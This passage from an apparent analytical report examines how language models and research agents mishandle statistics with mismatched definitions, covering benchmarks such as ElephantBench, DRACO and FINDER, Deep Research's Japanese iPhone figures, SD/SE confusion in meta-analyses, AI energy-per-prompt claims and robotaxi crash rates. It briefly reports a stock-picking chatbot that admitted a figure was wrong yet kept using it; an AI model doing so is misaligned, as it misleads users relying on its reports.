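| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
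| Average of all 32 models | 25.0% | | |

The best models almost always gave at least one of the two answers, but they left out the other about half the time. For 206 questions, no model gave a complete answer. Models did better when the less common account appeared on more web pages, as one would expect if they were relying on memory.

Pan and colleagues also sorted the questions by why the sources disagreed. On average, 38.9% of answers were complete when sources measured or estimated something differently, and 30.5% were complete when they differed in scope or definition. The average was only about 18% both for events that changed over time and for plain contradictions between reports.

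Scope and definition is the category closest to mismatches, and it seems to be the largest. The paper gives the four category sizes as 86, 459, 291 and 258 questions. These sizes produce the overall average of 25.0% only if 459 questions are about scope or definition and 86 are about measurement. The 459 questions cover only 175 separate disagreements, because many are about the same disagreement but worded differently.

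Models therefore did somewhat better than average on differences of definition. The 30.5% is low partly because the 32 models include several very small ones, so it doesn't show how well current flagship models perform. Turning on reasoning made no significant difference in this category.

ElephantBench tests what models remember without sources, so it doesn't measure whether they can detect incompatible definitions behind two figures they are given. Its instructions also tell models to report all the values they recall and to note that sources disagree, a hint that a user with a mismatched comparison doesn't give.

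A model can get full marks for giving both values without explaining why they differ. Mother Teresa's date of birth appears as both 26 and 27 August 1910, and 18 of the 32 models gave both dates. Most of those answers also explained that she was born on the first and baptised on the second, which is the kind of understanding we are looking for.

Sometimes the scoring may even penalize a model that distinguishes definitions correctly. One question asks when the video game *Kingdom Hearts Re:coded* came out in Europe. One source gives 14 January 2011 for Europe, and another gives 11 January for "the west". A model that treated the second date as not specific to Europe might sensibly give only the first, and would get partial credit. No model gave both dates.

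### Full Fact's daily questions

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as asylum support and voter identification.

Many of the answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive topics. But several chatbots described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied throughout it. England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland set many of their own policies, so this is a boundary error, though it involves rules rather than statistics. Some chatbots also presented out-of-date policies or figures as current, which is a reference-period error.

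These answers are better evidence about unprompted behaviour than a True or False verdict, because the chatbot had to decide whether to mention a limit. They don't directly test comparisons, since each question needs only one correct answer. Full Fact could extend the test with little extra work by asking, for example, whether a benefit is more generous in Scotland than in England when the two governments publish figures for different groups of people. It already has fact-checkers who can recognise a good answer, and asking daily would show whether a chatbot mentions the difference consistently.

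## Errors by AI research assistants: a smartphone table and medical data

A *research agent* is a language model that searches, reads sources and writes a report over many steps. It often has to put dozens of figures in a table, which makes comparisons hard to avoid. Readers naturally compare figures in the same column, so a table can mislead them even if the surrounding text never compares the figures.

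### Japan's iPhones in OpenAI's sample report

OpenAI launched a research agent called Deep Research in February 2025. Its product page included a sample report on smartphones. In *The Deep Research problem*, published that month, the technology analyst Benedict Evans checked one entry in the report's table. The entry gave the Japanese market as 69% iOS (the iPhone's operating system) and 31% Android.

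The table had two sources, Statcounter and Statista. Statcounter measures web traffic, and Evans found that it had not shown 69% for more than a year. Statista republishes other organisations' data, in this case from the research firm Kantar Worldpanel. Evans also found a survey by a Japanese regulator.

| Source | iOS | Android | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research's table | 69% | 31% | "Adoption", undefined |
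| Kantar Worldpanel, through Statista | 36% | 63% | Unclear, possibly sales |
| Japanese regulator's survey | About 47% | About 53% | Phones in use |

Some of this spread could be real, because traffic, sales and phones in use are different measures. Suppose a country has 10 million iPhones and 10 million Android phones. iPhone owners load 30 web pages a day and keep a phone for four years, while Android owners load 20 pages a day and keep a phone for two and a half years.

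| Measure | iPhones | Android phones | iPhone share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones in use | 10 million | 10 million | 50% |
| Web pages loaded per day | 300 million | 200 million | 60% |
| Phones sold per year | 2.5 million | 4 million | 38% |

All three shares are correct, but they have different denominators. Evans objects to Statcounter because it measures traffic. People tend to use iPhones more than other phones, so traffic overstates iPhone ownership. Kantar's figures move by up to 20 percentage points from month to month, and the mix of phones people own can't change that fast. Monthly sales can, for example when a new iPhone comes out, but Evans is not sure what Kantar was tracking.

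### A wrong number and a wrong measure

Deep Research made two separate errors. One was a misreading, because 69% matched neither source at the time. It may have been an old Statcounter figure, since Evans rules out only the previous year or so. Swapping Kantar's two columns would have given 63% for iOS, so a swap does not explain the error.

The other error, the mismatch, was to offer web traffic as a measure of adoption. If Deep Research had copied Statcounter's latest figure perfectly, it would have passed a check against its source but still been wrong for a reader who wanted to know how many people in Japan own an iPhone. An agent can also make the opposite mistake by choosing the regulator's survey and then copying it badly.

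The ambiguous request was partly to blame. OpenAI's example asked for "adoption", which, as Evans points out, could mean unit sales, phones in use, share of use or share of spending on apps. A company that makes phone cases would want phones in use, while one that sells apps would probably want spending. Deep Research gave a single figure without establishing which measure was meant. An agent that can't tell should ask or, if it can't ask, choose one measure and name it in the column heading.

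Evans concludes that raising a table's accuracy from 85% to 91% doesn't help, because a reader who has to check every number saves no time. This conclusion is too strong as a general rule, and Evans accepts that an expert could turn a flawed draft into a good report in hours instead of days. A table that gave the definition beside each figure would also make mismatches much quicker to find. But the argument holds for readers who don't know the subject, because they can't tell which entries are wrong.

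One entry in one sample report can't show how often research agents make such errors. This error is still notable because it appeared on a product page, where OpenAI had good reason to choose a strong example.

### How later research agents do

That version of Deep Research is many model generations old. Later agents do much better, although published tests mostly measure skills other than checking whether statistics are comparable.

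In *DeepSearchQA*, a test from January 2026, Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent answered 66% of tasks completely correctly. Two of its failures resemble the smartphone table. In one, the agent found all the right countries but not the quantities it needed to rank them, so it estimated the quantities and got the order wrong. In the other, the task named the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics as the source. The agent found the bureau's data but kept searching elsewhere and gave an answer that was only partly correct.

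*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma et al., 2026) found that leading agents met less than 68% of experts' criteria on average, mainly because they missed implicit context and reasoned poorly about the information they had retrieved. An agent needs implicit context to work out which kind of "adoption" a user has in mind.

The highest scores come from *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark of 100 research tasks from the AI search company Perplexity. A language model grades each report against an average of 39 criteria that experts helped write. In February 2026, Perplexity's own agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored highest, with 70.5%. OpenAI's Deep Research, running on o3, scored 52.1%. By June, Claude Mythos 5 had reached 86.4%, according to Steel.dev's leaderboard *DRACO* (2026).

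This looks like a gain of 16 points in four months, but the two top scores came from different judges. Gemini 3 Pro marked the February reports and Claude Opus 4.6 marked Mythos 5's. Steel.dev warns that a change of judge can move a score by 10 to 25 points. Its leaderboard nevertheless ranks all the scores in one list, with these results for two systems:

| System | Rank | Score in the ranking | Score from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as judge |
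|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 80.4% (judge: Claude Opus 4.6) | 58.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 8 | 65.3% (judge: Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 65.3% |

Opus 4.8 ranks five places above Fable 5, but Fable 5 is 6.5 points ahead under the only judge that scored both. (Fable 5's score covers only 93 of the 100 tasks because its content filters blocked the rest.) Comparing scores from different judges therefore reverses the order of the two systems. Steel.dev names the judge beside each score and tells readers to compare only scores from the same judge, so a careful agent could avoid the mistake, but one that copied only the ranks and scores into a report would repeat it.

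Like-for-like scores have also improved. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 77.7% and Mythos 5 scored 86.4%. The flagship models released since June probably score even higher.

### Whether the tests score comparability

A high DRACO score doesn't guarantee that an agent would avoid mismatched figures. DRACO groups its 3,934 criteria under factual accuracy, breadth and depth of analysis, presentation quality and citation quality. Comparability isn't a category with its own score. The closest wording in the group descriptions is "synthesis across sources" and "precise terminology", and a criterion about comparability could fit under either.

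Perplexity also removed much of the difficulty when it prepared the tasks. One user had asked about "robotics adoption rates", which is as vague as smartphone adoption. In the finished task, this became a penetration rate for Saudi Arabia, with the "number of installed industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers" as the suggested measure. An agent therefore no longer had to choose a denominator or ask about it.

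*DRACO* acknowledges that the rewriting may make tasks too specific. Each task also allows only one request and one response, so an agent gets no credit for asking a clarifying question.

The rewriting created chances to test comparability. For example, one request about the pay of Google's chief executive became a comparison of Google, Meta and Apple. American companies publish more than one total for their chief executive's pay, and these totals differ in how they value share awards. An expert could easily add a criterion requiring the report to use the same total for all three.

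*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) presents FINDER, another benchmark of 100 tasks. Experts wrote its 419 checklist items. One item, "Multidimensional Comparison Clearly Structured", requires a report on three well-known investors to compare their values, decision-making and risk control. An agent can satisfy this item with figures that don't match, as long as it compares the investors on each point.

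The OPPO team also sorted the failures in about 1,000 reports into 14 types. The type closest to a mismatch of definitions is "information integration failure". It accounts for 2.9% of the failures, and its definition includes "a lack of effective alignment across data sources and processing standards". The published example shows a different problem, a report with only 14 devices in its tables despite a claim to cover more than 25.

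A much better example of a mismatch appears under "information handling deficiency". Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had to estimate the Chinese market for carbon contact strips, the parts through which a metro train draws current from an overhead line. It assumed that each train needs new strips six times a year, or once every 100,000 km. This came from a 2017 report on *high-speed* trains. The agent had also found and cited a 2023 paper about strip wear on a metro line in Guangzhou, but did not use it for the estimate.

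Simple arithmetic would have exposed the problem:

6 × 100,000 km = 600,000 km a year, or about 1,640 km a day

A train in service for 18 hours a day would have to average 91 km/h, including stops, which a high-speed train can do but an ordinary metro train can't. If a metro train covered 120,000 km a year, the same rate of wear would mean 1.2 replacements, and the estimated market would be five times too large. The OPPO team reasonably treats this case as a failure to use the better source, so anyone counting "integration failures" would miss it.

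The low share of integration failures is therefore weak evidence that mismatches are rare. Language models also did the first round of sorting, with experts reviewing samples. "Six replacements a year" looks normal unless the model checks where the number came from, so the sorting can miss errors that the agent missed.

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more recent set of error types. The closest to missing a difference in definitions is "contradiction neglect and sourcing bias", in which an agent overlooks conflicting sources or relies too heavily on one. It fits the smartphone table well, since iOS can't have 69%, 47% and 36% of the same thing. It doesn't fit regions A and B, because 8% unemployment in one region doesn't contradict 15% in another. An agent that looked only for contradictions would miss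 most mismatched comparisons between places.

### Mismatches planted in consulting tasks

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) tested three agents on a benchmark of 70 management consulting tasks, each with two to four files. The files contain deliberate traps, such as tables in different units and footnotes that contradict the main text.

In one task, a telecom company wants to know how its call centre compares with the best in the industry. Its calls take 6.8 minutes on average, and the figure on a slide for the industry's top performers is 5.5 minutes. According to a footnote in another file, the 5.5-minute figure excludes training, coaching and complex calls. The corrected figure is 6.2 minutes.

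| Figure for the top performers | Company's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 minutes, as published | 6.8 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| 6.2 minutes, corrected | 6.8 minutes | 0.6 minutes |

The company's calls are still too long, but more than half of the apparent gap comes from measuring call length with different boundaries. The test is realistic because the agent has to connect a number in one file with a definition in another. But it doesn't test unprompted detection, because the prompt warns that the benchmark data "may be directionally misleading" and tells the agent to reconstruct the true figures where necessary.

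Former consultants marked the responses and explained their marks in writing. A language model then labelled the problems they described:

| Agent | Responses | "Trap not caught" | "No files read" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 with web search | 70 | 24 | 27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro deep research | 70 | 13 | 4 |
| o3 deep research | 70 | 10 | 3 |

The middle column adds up to 47 of 210 responses, or 22%, but this isn't the rate at which agents miss mismatches, because the label covers every kind of trap, including odd date formats, and a consultant may not have mentioned every trap that an agent missed. Claude's total is also hard to interpret, because an agent that never opened the files had no chance to find the footnote. The result would be much more useful if Asthana and colleagues reported how often each agent caught each type of trap, counting only the responses where the agent had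 read the files.

Overall, only 13% to 16% of each agent's responses met the benchmark's standard for acceptable work. Newer models would probably score higher, but no other test of research agents in this report is as relevant to comparability.

### Dollars, euros and last year's share price

Chatbots that pick shares make similar errors without anyone planting them. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, published by Spain's securities regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index every month from April 2025 to January 2026. The chatbots sometimes mixed accounting periods, currencies and even companies "as if they were directly comparable".

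In one case, a chatbot added a company's debt in dollars to its market value in euros. Such an error can be very hard to see when the two currencies have similar values. Suppose a company has a market value of €20 billion and debts of $11 billion, and a euro is worth $1.10. The debts are worth €10 billion, so the correct total is €30 billion. Adding the numbers without converting gives 31 billion, only 3% too high. If the same debts were in a currency worth a twentieth of a euro, they would be recorded as 200 billion. The unconverted total would then be 220 billion, and someone would probably notice.

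In another case, a chatbot used a company's 2025 earnings with its 2024 share price. The ratio of price to earnings is a common measure of whether a share is cheap. Here is how such a mistake affects an invented company:

| | Share price | Earnings per share | Price ÷ earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | €20 | €1.00 | 20 |
| 2025 | €30 | €1.50 | 20 |
| 2024 price, 2025 earnings | €20 | €1.50 | 13.3 |

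The ratio was 20 in both years, but the mixed version makes the share look a third cheaper. This mistake tends to favour companies with growing earnings, so it could bias a whole ranking.

The chatbots created some mismatches themselves. They scored companies on different scales in response to similar requests, or did the full calculation for some companies and a simplified one for others. Better metadata can't prevent this, because the source figures may all be comparable until the chatbot processes them. A chatbot could also acknowledge that a figure was wrong and then keep using it.

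Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk give no error rates because, they say, these depend heavily on the prompt and the model. They report that the errors became less common over the ten months but had not disappeared by January 2026. Small models can already convert units well when they write out their working, so the remaining difficulty is probably noticing that a conversion is needed.

The investment results are a poor guide to the quality of the comparisons, because share prices depend on many other things. When the prompt specified which financial measures to use, portfolios based on the chatbots' scores beat the index by an average of 2.2 percentage points a month, even though the chatbots kept making errors. When a person also reviewed and corrected the reasoning, the portfolios beat it by 3.0 points.

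### Standard deviations and standard errors

In medicine, a *meta-analysis* pools the results of many studies to get a more precise estimate than any single study can give. Someone has to copy the averages, the numbers of patients and a measure of spread from each paper. This work is slow, and a language model could take it over. Papers use two measures of spread that are easy to confuse.

The *standard deviation* (SD) describes how much individual patients differ from one another. The *standard error* (SE) describes how precisely the study has estimated the average. With n patients,

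SE = SD ÷ √n

If 100 patients have an SD of 10 points on a pain scale, the SE is 10 ÷ √100 = 1 point. Doubling the number of patients would leave the SD about the same but shrink the SE. Papers often print an average as "52 ± 1" and identify the second number as the SD or the SE only in a footnote, or not at all.

Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each of two groups, both with an SD of 10, and the treated group does 5 points better. Someone enters the SE of 1 as the SD for both groups. The consequence of this error depends on how the meta-analysis expresses the result.

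If the studies used different scales, the analyst divides each difference by the SD to get a *standardised effect*. The correct effect is 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5, and the mistaken one is 5 ÷ 1 = 5, which is ten times too large. The mistake inflates the effect by a factor of √n, so the error is larger in bigger trials.

If all the studies used the same scale, the analyst can pool the differences in points. The difference of 5 points stays correct, but the trial gets the wrong weight. In the simplest method, a trial's weight is 1 divided by the variance of its difference:

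weight = 1 ÷ (SD²/n + SD²/n)

With the correct SD, this is 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5. With the SE, it is 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.01) = 50, which is a hundred times too large. Combining this trial with nine others of the same size and SD, each of which found a difference of 2 points, shows the effect of the error.

| | SD entered correctly | SE entered as the SD |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised effect in the 5-point trial | 0.5 | 5 |
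| Weight of that trial's difference in points | 0.5 | 50 |
| Its share of the total weight of ten trials | 10% | 92% |
| Pooled difference across ten trials | 2.3 points | 4.8 points |

One wrong entry has more than doubled the pooled result and left the other nine trials with almost no influence on it. Methods that allow for real differences between trials would limit the error's effect because they weight the trials more equally.

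One version of the error is easier to catch than the other. A standardised effect of 5 means that the average treated patient did better than almost everyone in the other group. Few treatments are that good, so a reader who knows the field should suspect a mistake. A pooled difference of 4.8 points looks ordinary, and someone would have to check the weights to find the problem.

A model can't tell an SD from an SE by checking units, since both are in points for a pain score. It may find the answer in the footnote. If not, a supposed SD of 1 stands out when nine other trials on the same scale have SDs of about 10. Once a model has recognised an SE, it can easily get the SD by multiplying by √n. Like the factor that turned region A's ratio into a rate, √n has to come from the same study as the figure it converts.

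### Missing values and wrong values

In a benchmark of language models extracting data for meta-analyses, 87.8% of the errors were missing fields and 10.3% were wrong values, including values from misaligned subgroups. These are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how accurate the models were.

The split is still fairly good news for anyone who checks the results, because a missing field leaves a gap that they can fill from the paper. A wrong value usually gives no sign that it is wrong. Out of 1,000 errors, a reviewer who only filled the gaps would deal with 878 and leave about 100 wrong values in place.

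Misaligned subgroups are a boundary problem. A paper may report results for all 200 patients and separately for the 80 who were over 65. If a model takes the average for one group and the standard deviation for the other, it has copied both numbers correctly, but they describe different groups of patients. As with the smartphone table, checking that each number appears in the source would not reveal the error.

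The broad category of wrong values also doesn't show how many were SEs entered as SDs. People confuse the two as well, so the fairest test would give the same papers to models and experienced reviewers and count this error separately. Some papers should label the measure clearly, while others should require readers to infer it from the number of patients and the other trials. The test should also include a few trials whose SDs really are small because their patients were unusually alike. A model that mistook those SDs for SEs and multiplied them by √n would make them far too large.

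## Comparing the energy used by AI prompts

Google has reported that a prompt to its chatbot Gemini uses 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity. OpenAI has reported 0.34 Wh for a ChatGPT query, and researchers at Microsoft have reported 0.31 Wh for a query to a large model. These figures differ in which energy use they include, what kind of average they use and what counts as a prompt, but a research agent could easily rank them anyway because they share a unit.

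A watt-hour is the energy that a one-watt device uses in an hour. Google's 0.24 Wh would run a 100-watt television for just under nine seconds.

### Google's measurement

The most detailed account comes from Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, published in August 2025. They used power readings from the machines that serve Gemini. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh, made up of four parts:

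| Part | Energy per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 Wh |
| Host processor and memory, which run the chips | 0.06 Wh |
| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh |
| Data-centre overhead, such as cooling | 0.02 Wh |

The calculation starts with the energy of every machine assigned to a Gemini model:

total energy = sum over all machines and hours of (power × time × PUE)

*Power* is the average draw of the machine's chips and host together during the hour. *Time* is how long the machine was assigned to the model, including idle time. *PUE*, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computers. Google's average is 1.09, so each watt-hour for a computer requires another 0.09 Wh for cooling, power conversion and other overhead.

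The researchers then split the total into overhead, idle machines, chips and host. They calculate the overhead by replacing PUE with PUE − 1, and the energy of idle machines by multiplying idle power by idle time. They subtract both from the total and divide the rest between chips and host in proportion to the power each draws. They then divide each part by the number of prompts. For example, a hypothetical machine that draws 1,000 watts for an hour accounts for 1,090 Wh including overhead. If it answers 4,500 prompts in that hour, each prompt uses 0.24 Wh.

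In *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, a post on the company's blog, Vahdat and Dean (2025) explain that Google counts idle machines because a reliable service needs spare capacity for traffic surges and breakdowns. Google's measurement covers only what the company controls, so it leaves out users' devices and outside networks. Elsworth and colleagues also leave out training, which they say future work should measure.

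### Two reasons for the lower figure

Many earlier studies counted only the energy used by active chips. When Google's researchers imitated that approach, they got 0.10 Wh for the same median prompt. Vahdat and Dean attribute this lower figure to counting only active chips, but according to the paper, the researchers also used only the 10% of data centres with the lowest energy use per prompt, to imitate a benchmark on busy machines.

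The paper gives enough detail to separate the two changes:

| | All data centres | Most efficient 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at work only | 0.14 Wh | 0.10 Wh |
| Full boundary | 0.24 Wh | 0.17 Wh |

The full figure is 2.4 times the narrow one because it uses a wider boundary, which multiplies the figure by about 1.7, and includes all the data centres, which multiplies it by 1.4. A model that read only the blog post would attribute the whole difference to the boundary.

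### OpenAI's missing boundary

OpenAI's figure comes from a June 2025 blog post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, which Willison (2025) quotes. Altman wrote that "the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours" and compared this with the energy used by an oven and a lightbulb, but did not say what the figure included or how it was calculated.

Nobody outside OpenAI can convert this figure to Google's boundary, because boundaries have no fixed conversion factor. Google's own ratios can still illustrate how much the missing definition might matter:

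| If OpenAI's 0.34 Wh covers | Calculation | Figure on Google's full boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Everything that Google counts | 0.34 × 1 | 0.34 Wh |
| Chips at work, in all data centres | 0.34 × 1.7 | 0.58 Wh |
| Chips at work, in the most efficient data centres | 0.34 × 2.4 | 0.82 Wh |

The same published number could mean that a ChatGPT query uses 1.4 or 3.4 times as much energy as a Gemini prompt. These figures aren't estimates of ChatGPT's energy use, since OpenAI's chips and data centres may have quite different ratios.

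OpenAI's figure is higher than Google's in all three rows, but Altman gave an average and Google gave a median, so the ranking is uncertain as well as the size of the gap.

### Median and average prompts

A few very demanding prompts can raise the average a lot while barely moving the median. Elsworth and colleagues therefore chose the median as a better guide to typical use. Their method is unusual, though, because they calculate the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, rank the models by that average, and report the figure for the model that serves the middle prompt.

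Suppose Gemini used only two models:

| | Share of prompts | Average energy per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 60% | 0.24 Wh |
| Larger model | 40% | 0.60 Wh |

Google's method would give 0.24 Wh, because the smaller model serves the median prompt. The average over all prompts would be 0.6 × 0.24 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.38 Wh, more than OpenAI's 0.34 Wh. The paper doesn't give the real mix of models, so a reader can't tell which company's average is higher.

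As with youth unemployment, the right measure depends on the question. Someone curious about the energy used by their own short prompts may prefer the median, but someone planning a power supply needs the average, because multiplying it by the number of prompts gives the total energy used.

The Microsoft study *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025; published in *Joule* in 2026) simulated queries to three large open models. It did not measure a Microsoft product. The median query used 0.31 Wh, and the middle half used between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

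The 0.31 Wh includes the whole server and data-centre overhead, but not the spare capacity that Google counts. The researchers add spare capacity and networking only when they calculate the energy for a billion queries a day, by multiplying by 1.31. Their total is 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or 0.73 Wh per query. The other two figures in this table follow from the same factor:

| Microsoft study | Without spare capacity | With spare capacity and networking |
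|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.31 Wh | 0.41 Wh |
| Average | 0.56 Wh | 0.73 Wh |

These four figures describe the same simulated queries, but the difference between the smallest and largest is four times the difference between Google's 0.24 Wh and OpenAI's 0.34 Wh.

Oviedo and colleagues list their figure of 0.31 Wh in a table with Google's and OpenAI's, and warn that the comparison isn't standardised. They wanted to show that older estimates such as 2.9 Wh are too high for current services. The table is good enough for that purpose, but not for ranking the companies.

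### What counts as a prompt

The length of the reply matters even more than these choices. The median reply in the Microsoft study was 300 tokens. When the researchers raised this to 5,000 tokens, as in long reasoning, the median energy per query rose from 0.31 to 3.91 Wh. Google and OpenAI don't report the length of the prompts or replies behind their figures.

The estimates also count prompts differently. Google divides by the number of prompts users send, and includes the energy used by supporting models that route or rank them. Oviedo and colleagues count each exchange with a model as one query, so an agent that calls a model ten times to complete one request makes ten queries. At 0.31 Wh each, the request would use 3.1 Wh. For this reason, Mytton argues in *Energy use of AI inference* that energy per completed task is becoming a more useful measure.

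The figures' dates also affect the comparison. Google reports that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. A comparison of one company's 2024 figure with another's 2025 figure could therefore be wrong by much more than a factor of 2.4. Google's and OpenAI's figures are about a year and a half old, and the Microsoft study simulated models and chips that are no longer the newest.

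Estimates can differ even for the same model. Elsworth and colleagues report a roughly sixfold spread for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. One method gave about 1.7 Wh per prompt (580 prompts per kilowatt-hour) and another about 0.28 Wh (3,600 prompts per kilowatt-hour). The higher figure comes from AI Energy Score, a benchmark that runs one prompt at a time. Commercial services run many prompts together, so the prompts share the chip's energy use. The lower figure apparently comes from ML.ENERGY, a benchmark that simulates this shared use. In the Microsoft study's table, a later ML.ENERGY result for this model is 0.04 Wh, compared with 1.01 Wh from AI Energy Score after an adjustment for numerical precision.

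Both benchmarks mainly measure the energy the chips use, so the boundary probably explains little of the gap. A model that checked only whether the boundaries matched could accept a comparison that was wrong by a factor of 25.

### Water and carbon

Google's paper also contains a mismatch. It reports that the median prompt uses 0.26 millilitres (mL) of water, "orders of magnitude less than previous estimates" of 45 to 50 mL, but the 0.26 mL covers only the water that data centres consume for cooling.

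The 45 mL figure comes from the French company Mistral AI and covers a 400-token reply from its assistant. Mistral took it from a life-cycle assessment, which normally also counts the water used to generate electricity and make hardware. The 50 mL figure is the top of a range from research by Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, and includes the water used to generate electricity. Ren calls Google's comparison misleading, Calma reported in The Verge (*Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops*). Microsoft's 2026 estimate of up to 0.067 mL of cooling water for a typical query is a much closer match for Google's figure.

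Ren and Alex de Vries-Gao, the researcher behind the 2.9 Wh estimate, also object to Google's carbon figure of 0.03 grams per prompt. The figure is *market-based*, which means Google gets credit for the clean energy it buys. Both researchers told Calma that Google should also have published a *location-based* figure, which reflects the mix of power on the local grids.

Readers can make this correction themselves, because the paper gives both emission factors for 2024:

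| | Emissions per kWh | Electricity for 0.24 Wh | Hardware and other emissions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-based | 94 g | 0.023 g | 0.010 g | 0.03 g |
| Location-based | 345 g | 0.083 g | 0.010 g | 0.09 g |

The location-based figure is nearly three times as high. Anyone comparing Gemini with a service that reports location-based emissions should use the second row.

The omission of training is harder to correct. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, praises the detail of Google's measurement but calls the omission a major one for anyone interested in the full life cycle. Google's boundary is reasonable for estimating how much energy one more prompt adds, since the training energy has already been used, but it is too narrow for estimating Gemini's total energy use.

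### Standards and disclosure rules

A standard could settle some of these disputes. In February 2026, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, approved *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems*. Under ETSI's final draft (2026), a European version with equivalent technical content, companies are to report the boundaries of their assessments and give separate energy figures for training and for answering prompts. For text, the draft suggests stating the number of prompt, generated and thinking tokens. It counts direct and indirect water use, as Ren wants, but gives priority to market-based emissions data, which Google uses, where available.

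The G7's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (May 2026) lists these voluntary guidelines among 13 efforts to measure or report AI's use of resources. It states that Google's disclosure covers only prompt answering and direct water use, while Mistral's assessment also covers training. A model with this list would have the information needed to flag the comparison between 0.26 mL and 45 mL as questionable. The list includes no disclosure from OpenAI.

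The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their energy use, but it is unlikely to produce comparable public figures soon. The *Model Documentation Form* in the EU's code of practice records the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours, but for answering prompts it records only the amount of computation. Developers give this information to the authorities on request, not to the public.

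They can also enter "N/A" for training energy if a supplier hasn't given them the information they need to estimate it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*, reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the EU Ombudsman that this exemption violates the Act. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Energy and resource efficiency* that standards bodies have not yet delivered the standards that would set detailed requirements. The European Commission is exploring an energy label for AI models, but it lacks a legal basis for one under the Act, according to MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system*.

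### An AI-written comparison

No published AI-written report seems to rank the companies by these figures. The closest is an answer in *Digging Deeper*, which the environmental group Global Footprint Network published in August 2026 without naming the model that wrote the answer. The group had asked chatbots about energy per query and got 0.24 Wh for Gemini and 0.3 to 0.34 Wh for "ChatGPT / Claude". It then asked a model to reconcile these figures with a 2023 paper that implied ten to twenty times as much.

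The model's response included a good explanation of the old estimate. The 2.9 Wh came from dividing the estimated daily consumption of ChatGPT's servers, 564 megawatt-hours, by 195 million requests. The estimate also assumed older chips and much longer exchanges than usual. The response also included the point that Google's figure is a median, so multiplying it by the number of queries worldwide would be a mistake.

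The model was less careful with the recent figures. It listed Google's 0.24 Wh, OpenAI's 0.34 Wh, the Microsoft study's 0.31 Wh and an estimate of 0.30 Wh from the research group Epoch AI, and concluded that the evidence "lines up surprisingly well". It described what Google's figure includes but didn't mention that OpenAI gave no such information, or that the Microsoft study's figure leaves out spare capacity. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although the model's conclusion that 0.3 Wh is the right order of magnitude is still reasonable.

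The model then estimated a subscriber's monthly electricity use by multiplying the number of ordinary queries by 0.3 to 0.7 Wh. The Microsoft study's total implies an average of 0.73 Wh, just above the top of that range. The model had distinguished the median from the average, but it didn't calculate the average for its own estimate.

Global Footprint Network doubled its AI-generated estimates, which excluded training, as a rough way to include it. The group asks readers for better data.

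The request to reconcile two very different figures was a strong hint to look for differences in definition. The model found such differences between the old estimate and the new ones, which disagreed, but missed two boundary problems among recent figures that happened to be close.

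## Comparing self-driving cars with human drivers

OpenAI did not say what its energy figure covers, so nobody outside the company can correct a comparison that uses it. The rules for counting car crashes, by contrast, are public. They differ between self-driving cars and human drivers, but researchers have corrected for much of the difference, in one case using a language model for part of the work.

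Most US data on self-driving crashes come from reports that companies must file under an order by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Until June 2025, companies had to report any contact that caused or allegedly caused even slight damage or injury. One company reported a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage, and they often don't. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a press release from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers.

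A crash rate also needs a denominator, usually miles driven, but the order doesn't require companies to report their mileage. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*.

### Tesla's robotaxis and the average driver

Electrek's January 2026 article *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* shows how much the counting rule matters. Tesla had reported nine robotaxi crashes in Austin, Texas, between July and November 2025. A chart in its earnings report put the fleet's total at about 500,000 miles, or one crash every 55,000 miles. Americans have about one *police-reported* crash every 500,000 miles, so the article concludes that Tesla's rate is nine times as high.

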